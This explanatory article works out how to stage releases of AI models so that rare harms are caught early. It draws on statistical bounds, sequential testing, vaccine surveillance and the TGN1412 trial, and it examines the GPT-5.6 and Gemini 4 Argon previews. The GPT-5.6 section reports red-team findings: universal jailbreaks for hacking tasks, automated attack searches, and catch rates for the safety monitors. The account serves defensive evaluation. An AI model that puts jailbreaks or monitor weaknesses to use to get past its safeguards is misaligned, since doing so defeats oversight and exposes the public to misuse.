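| Growth in total exposure per stage | Stages from 1,000 to 100 million user-months | Average harms in the next stage, if the rate is at the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 40 | 1 |
| Twofold | 17 | 3 |
| Fourfold | 9 | 9 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 27 |
| Hundredfold | 3 | 297 |
| All at once | 1 | 300,000 |

The figure for tenfold growth is 27 because the new exposure in the stage is 9n, and 9n × 3/n is 27. This figure assumes that nobody reacts until the stage is over. If the stage lasts a month, 27 harms is about one a day, and a developer who cuts off access three days after the first harm would see about three more. A quick response therefore makes tenfold steps much safer than they appear in the table.

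Consider how a tenfold schedule with weekly steps would handle the accident in the example. The developer stops expanding at the first accident and cuts off access three days later:

| Week | Users | Average accidents in a full week | Chance that the first accident comes in this week | Further accidents during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
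| 3 | 1 million | 2.3 | 70% | 1 |
| 4 | 10 million | 23 | 8% | 10 |

The developer almost certainly detects the fault before general release, most likely in the third week. The fault causes about 2.5 accidents on average, compared with 101 if the developer had admitted all 100 million people on the first day. If monitoring detects only 20% of accidents, the averages are about 12 and 105. The developer is very unlikely to find this fault in the first week, but would find a fault that affects 1 user in 1,000 that week, before 100,000 people had access.

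The schedule works only if each stage lasts longer than the developer takes to learn of an accident. If that takes three days and the release expands tenfold every day, the release will have grown a thousandfold before the developer finds out. Stages must also be long enough for the harm to appear, so weekly stages don't protect against harms that take months to develop.

Each stage should also bring in the kinds of people who will use the model later. A developer who first admits teenagers in the fourth week should treat their admission as a new release with its own first stage.

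### Checking the data repeatedly

If the rule is to stop at the first harm, the developer can check the results at every stage without weakening the upper bound on the harm rate. The bound falls below the true rate p only after 3/p exposures without a harm, and the chance of getting that far is 5% however often the developer checks.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely when a harm has a background rate and the developer is looking for an increase. With a standard test, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% with one check to 14% with five equally spaced checks and 25% with twenty. With enough checks, a false alarm is practically certain.

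Sequential tests avoid this by setting a threshold that allows for continuous checking. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War, to save on inspecting military supplies. To test whether a model has doubled the rate of a harm, let μ be the number of cases expected so far without the model and c the number observed. The observed count is

2^c × e^(−μ)

times as likely under a doubled rate as under the background rate. The developer raises the alarm when this ratio reaches 20. If the model is harmless, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if someone checks after every case.

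For a background rate of 1 in 10,000 a month, the thresholds are:

| User-months so far | Cases expected without the model | Cases expected if the model doubles the rate | Cases that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 40 | 34 |

If the model doubles the rate, the alarm comes after about 85,000 user-months on average, compared with 110,000 for a test that analyzes the data only once. The reduction is much larger for a worse model. If the rate were ten times the background rate, five or six cases would usually be enough to raise the alarm, after about 5,500 user-months. The test requires a reliable background rate, because with a wrong one it will eventually give the wrong answer.

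US health authorities use a more flexible version of this test to monitor new vaccines. Their Vaccine Safety Datalink combines the records of several large health-care organisations, and every week analysts compare the number of cases after vaccination with the number expected. This monitoring revealed a problem with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In one-year-olds, the vaccine caused about one extra fever-related seizure per 2,300 doses, compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. In 2008 the government's advisers withdrew their preference for the combined vaccine.

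Software companies run similar but faster tests called *canary releases*. A company sends perhaps 1% of its traffic to a new version, compares its crashes and errors with the old version's, and expands in steps over hours or days. If errors increase, an automated system often returns everyone to the old version. The method suits faults that are common, quick to appear and easy to reverse.

A canary release is much weaker at detecting rare, severe harms. If the developer in the example gave the new model to 1% of 100 million users for one day, the average number of accidents would be 0.33, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 28%. Nearly three in four such releases would end without an accident, even though an engineer used to canary releases might regard a million users as a very large test.

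### Spacing the first exposures: the TGN1412 trial

The first people to try something new deserve special caution, because it may have an undiscovered fault that affects almost everyone. A drug trial in London on March 13, 2006 showed the danger of spacing the first exposures too closely.

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to stimulate certain immune cells. Its German developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large as the one chosen for the first human trial. In that trial, eight healthy men were dosed about ten minutes apart, six with the drug and two with a placebo.

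All six men given the drug had a violent immune reaction within about 90 minutes. They then suffered multiple organ failure and needed intensive care. All survived, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

The harm rate was effectively 100%, so one volunteer would have been enough to reveal it. But the reaction took about an hour to show, and the staff gave the next dose after ten minutes. If they had waited a few hours after dosing the first man, five of the six would probably have escaped harm. An expert group appointed by the British government later recommended that trials of this kind dose one person at a time at first, leaving enough time between doses to observe any reaction.

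For an AI model, the equivalent is to give a new ability to a handful of users and wait longer than the response lag before admitting more. If a developer lets agents make payments for the first time, ten users over three days can reveal a fault that affects most payments. Ten users without a harm rule out only harm rates above 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three. That bound is very weak, but it excludes the worst possibilities within three days. The number of agents also matters, since one user can start a thousand at once.

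### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, but did not publish the number of partners in the cohort. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put it at roughly 20 customers. For comparison, nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026).

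The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI began widening the preview worldwide on July 7. General release followed two days later, on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the rollout to take about 24 hours.

The announcement did not say how many people at the 20 customers could use the model. If it was 500 at each, 10,000 people used it for 13 days, or about 4,300 user-months. If none of them had a severe accident, the upper bound on the accident rate would be 7 in 10,000 users a month, or about 70,000 accidents a month among 100 million users. Colleagues share systems and habits, so it may be fairer to count customers instead of users. If none of the 20 had a severe accident, the upper bound would be 14% of customers.

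A preview of this size would almost certainly have shown a fault that affected 1 user in 1,000 a month. OpenAI mainly wanted to learn whether its safeguards would let legitimate users work normally, where problems would be more common than that, and whether they limited misuse. Twenty customers are enough to detect excessive blocking, because honest users run into it quickly and complain, but they reveal little about misuse, because the government had approved every one of them.

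OpenAI's published evidence about misuse came from testers. Four private firms attacked the safeguards for over a month, starting on June 3, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. The company also ran automated attacks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. The best universal jailbreak from this search succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

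The British institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Its testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see at once how it had classified each attempt. Even so, the result suggests that skilled attackers would eventually get through, so the response lag at full scale is especially important. OpenAI says it has a rapid process for reproducing and fixing new jailbreaks and will continue automated attacks on its own safeguards after release.

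OpenAI also tested its monitors on deliberately difficult examples, and they caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases. At 80.6% sensitivity, the constant in the rule of three rises only from 3 to 3.7. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak would be much harder to catch than these examples suggest.

The preview and the public release may also have involved different systems. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying the company made "many changes" during its talks with the government. Nextgov could not establish whether OpenAI had altered the models themselves, and OpenAI did not answer its questions (*OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026). If the models did change, the harm-free exposure from the preview may not count as evidence about the released version.

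The government requested the preview after a June executive order set up a voluntary process for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's own stated reason for releasing in stages was that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. That is a good reason, but 20 approved customers would try only a small part of those uses and combinations.

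### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's schedule for Gemini 4 Argon was the same length, from the announcement on September 30, 2026 to general release on October 13. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, reports that the model went to subscribers on the paid Pro and Ultra plans in Google's own app and its AI search, so the paywall still limited how fast the number of users could grow.

Until October 13, the only outside users of Argon were members of the Fairwind Program, Google's early-access scheme for defenders. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports that the programme has more than 650 partners. That figure covers the whole programme, which opened with a smaller model, not just the partners who used Argon. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that thousands of Google's employees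 were already using Argon.

A generous guess is that all 650 organisations had 20 people using Argon for 13 days, and that 5,000 employees had used it for a month. Together they would have produced about 10,600 user-months, close to the 10,000 in the main example. If there had been no severe accidents, the upper bound would be about 3 in 10,000 users a month before any correction. The corrections would be large, because security specialists and Google's engineers use a model very differently from the public.

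Riley reports that Fairwind members and Google's internal teams also used a different version of Argon, one without its guardrails against hacking. This made the release a harder test of the model's own behaviour, since fewer safeguards could stop a mistake from causing harm. But ordinary use of that version couldn't show how often the public version's guardrails would fail or block honest work.

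*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, the most notable published result. This benefit supports Google's decision to let defenders go first, but it is not evidence about how often the model causes harm.

Google's stated reason, from its chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu, was that releasing abilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process and still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. The 13 days gave defenders a head start and gave Google time to finish that work. Neither Google's schedule nor OpenAI's was long enough to reveal harms that take more than two weeks to appear.

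### What delay costs

When OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available, it argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so wide access would let defenders strengthen their systems while that advantage lasted. If the claim is right, delaying wide access also harms people, although nobody can identify them.

A developer can compare the benefit and harm of a slower expansion by counting severe harms. Suppose the model in the example would also prevent a severe harm, such as a missed diagnosis, for 1 user in a million each month. The four-week schedule above would delay this benefit for nearly all of the 100 million users, so about 90 severe harms would occur that the model would have prevented. The schedule would avoid about 98 accidents, but only if the model has the fault. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of that, the schedule would avoid about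 10 accidents on average, compared with the 90 harms it would fail to prevent.

Staged release is much more useful against a more common fault. If the model harms 1 user in 1,000 a month, an immediate general release with a three-day lag would cause about 10,000 accidents, while the staged release would cause about three. A 1% chance of such a fault is enough to justify the four weeks, since the schedule then avoids about 100 accidents on average. So the early stages are worth the delay mainly because small cohorts quickly reveal common faults that testing missed.

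For rare faults, a developer gains more from a shorter response lag, because it reduces the damage at full scale without keeping the model from anyone. If the lag were three hours instead of three days, the accident in the example would have about five victims in an immediate general release, and the four-week schedule would save only three or four of them. For the intolerable events in OpenAI's three scenarios, even a fast response comes too late, so the developer has to weigh the drawbacks of delay against whatever evidence precursors and red-team tests can provide.
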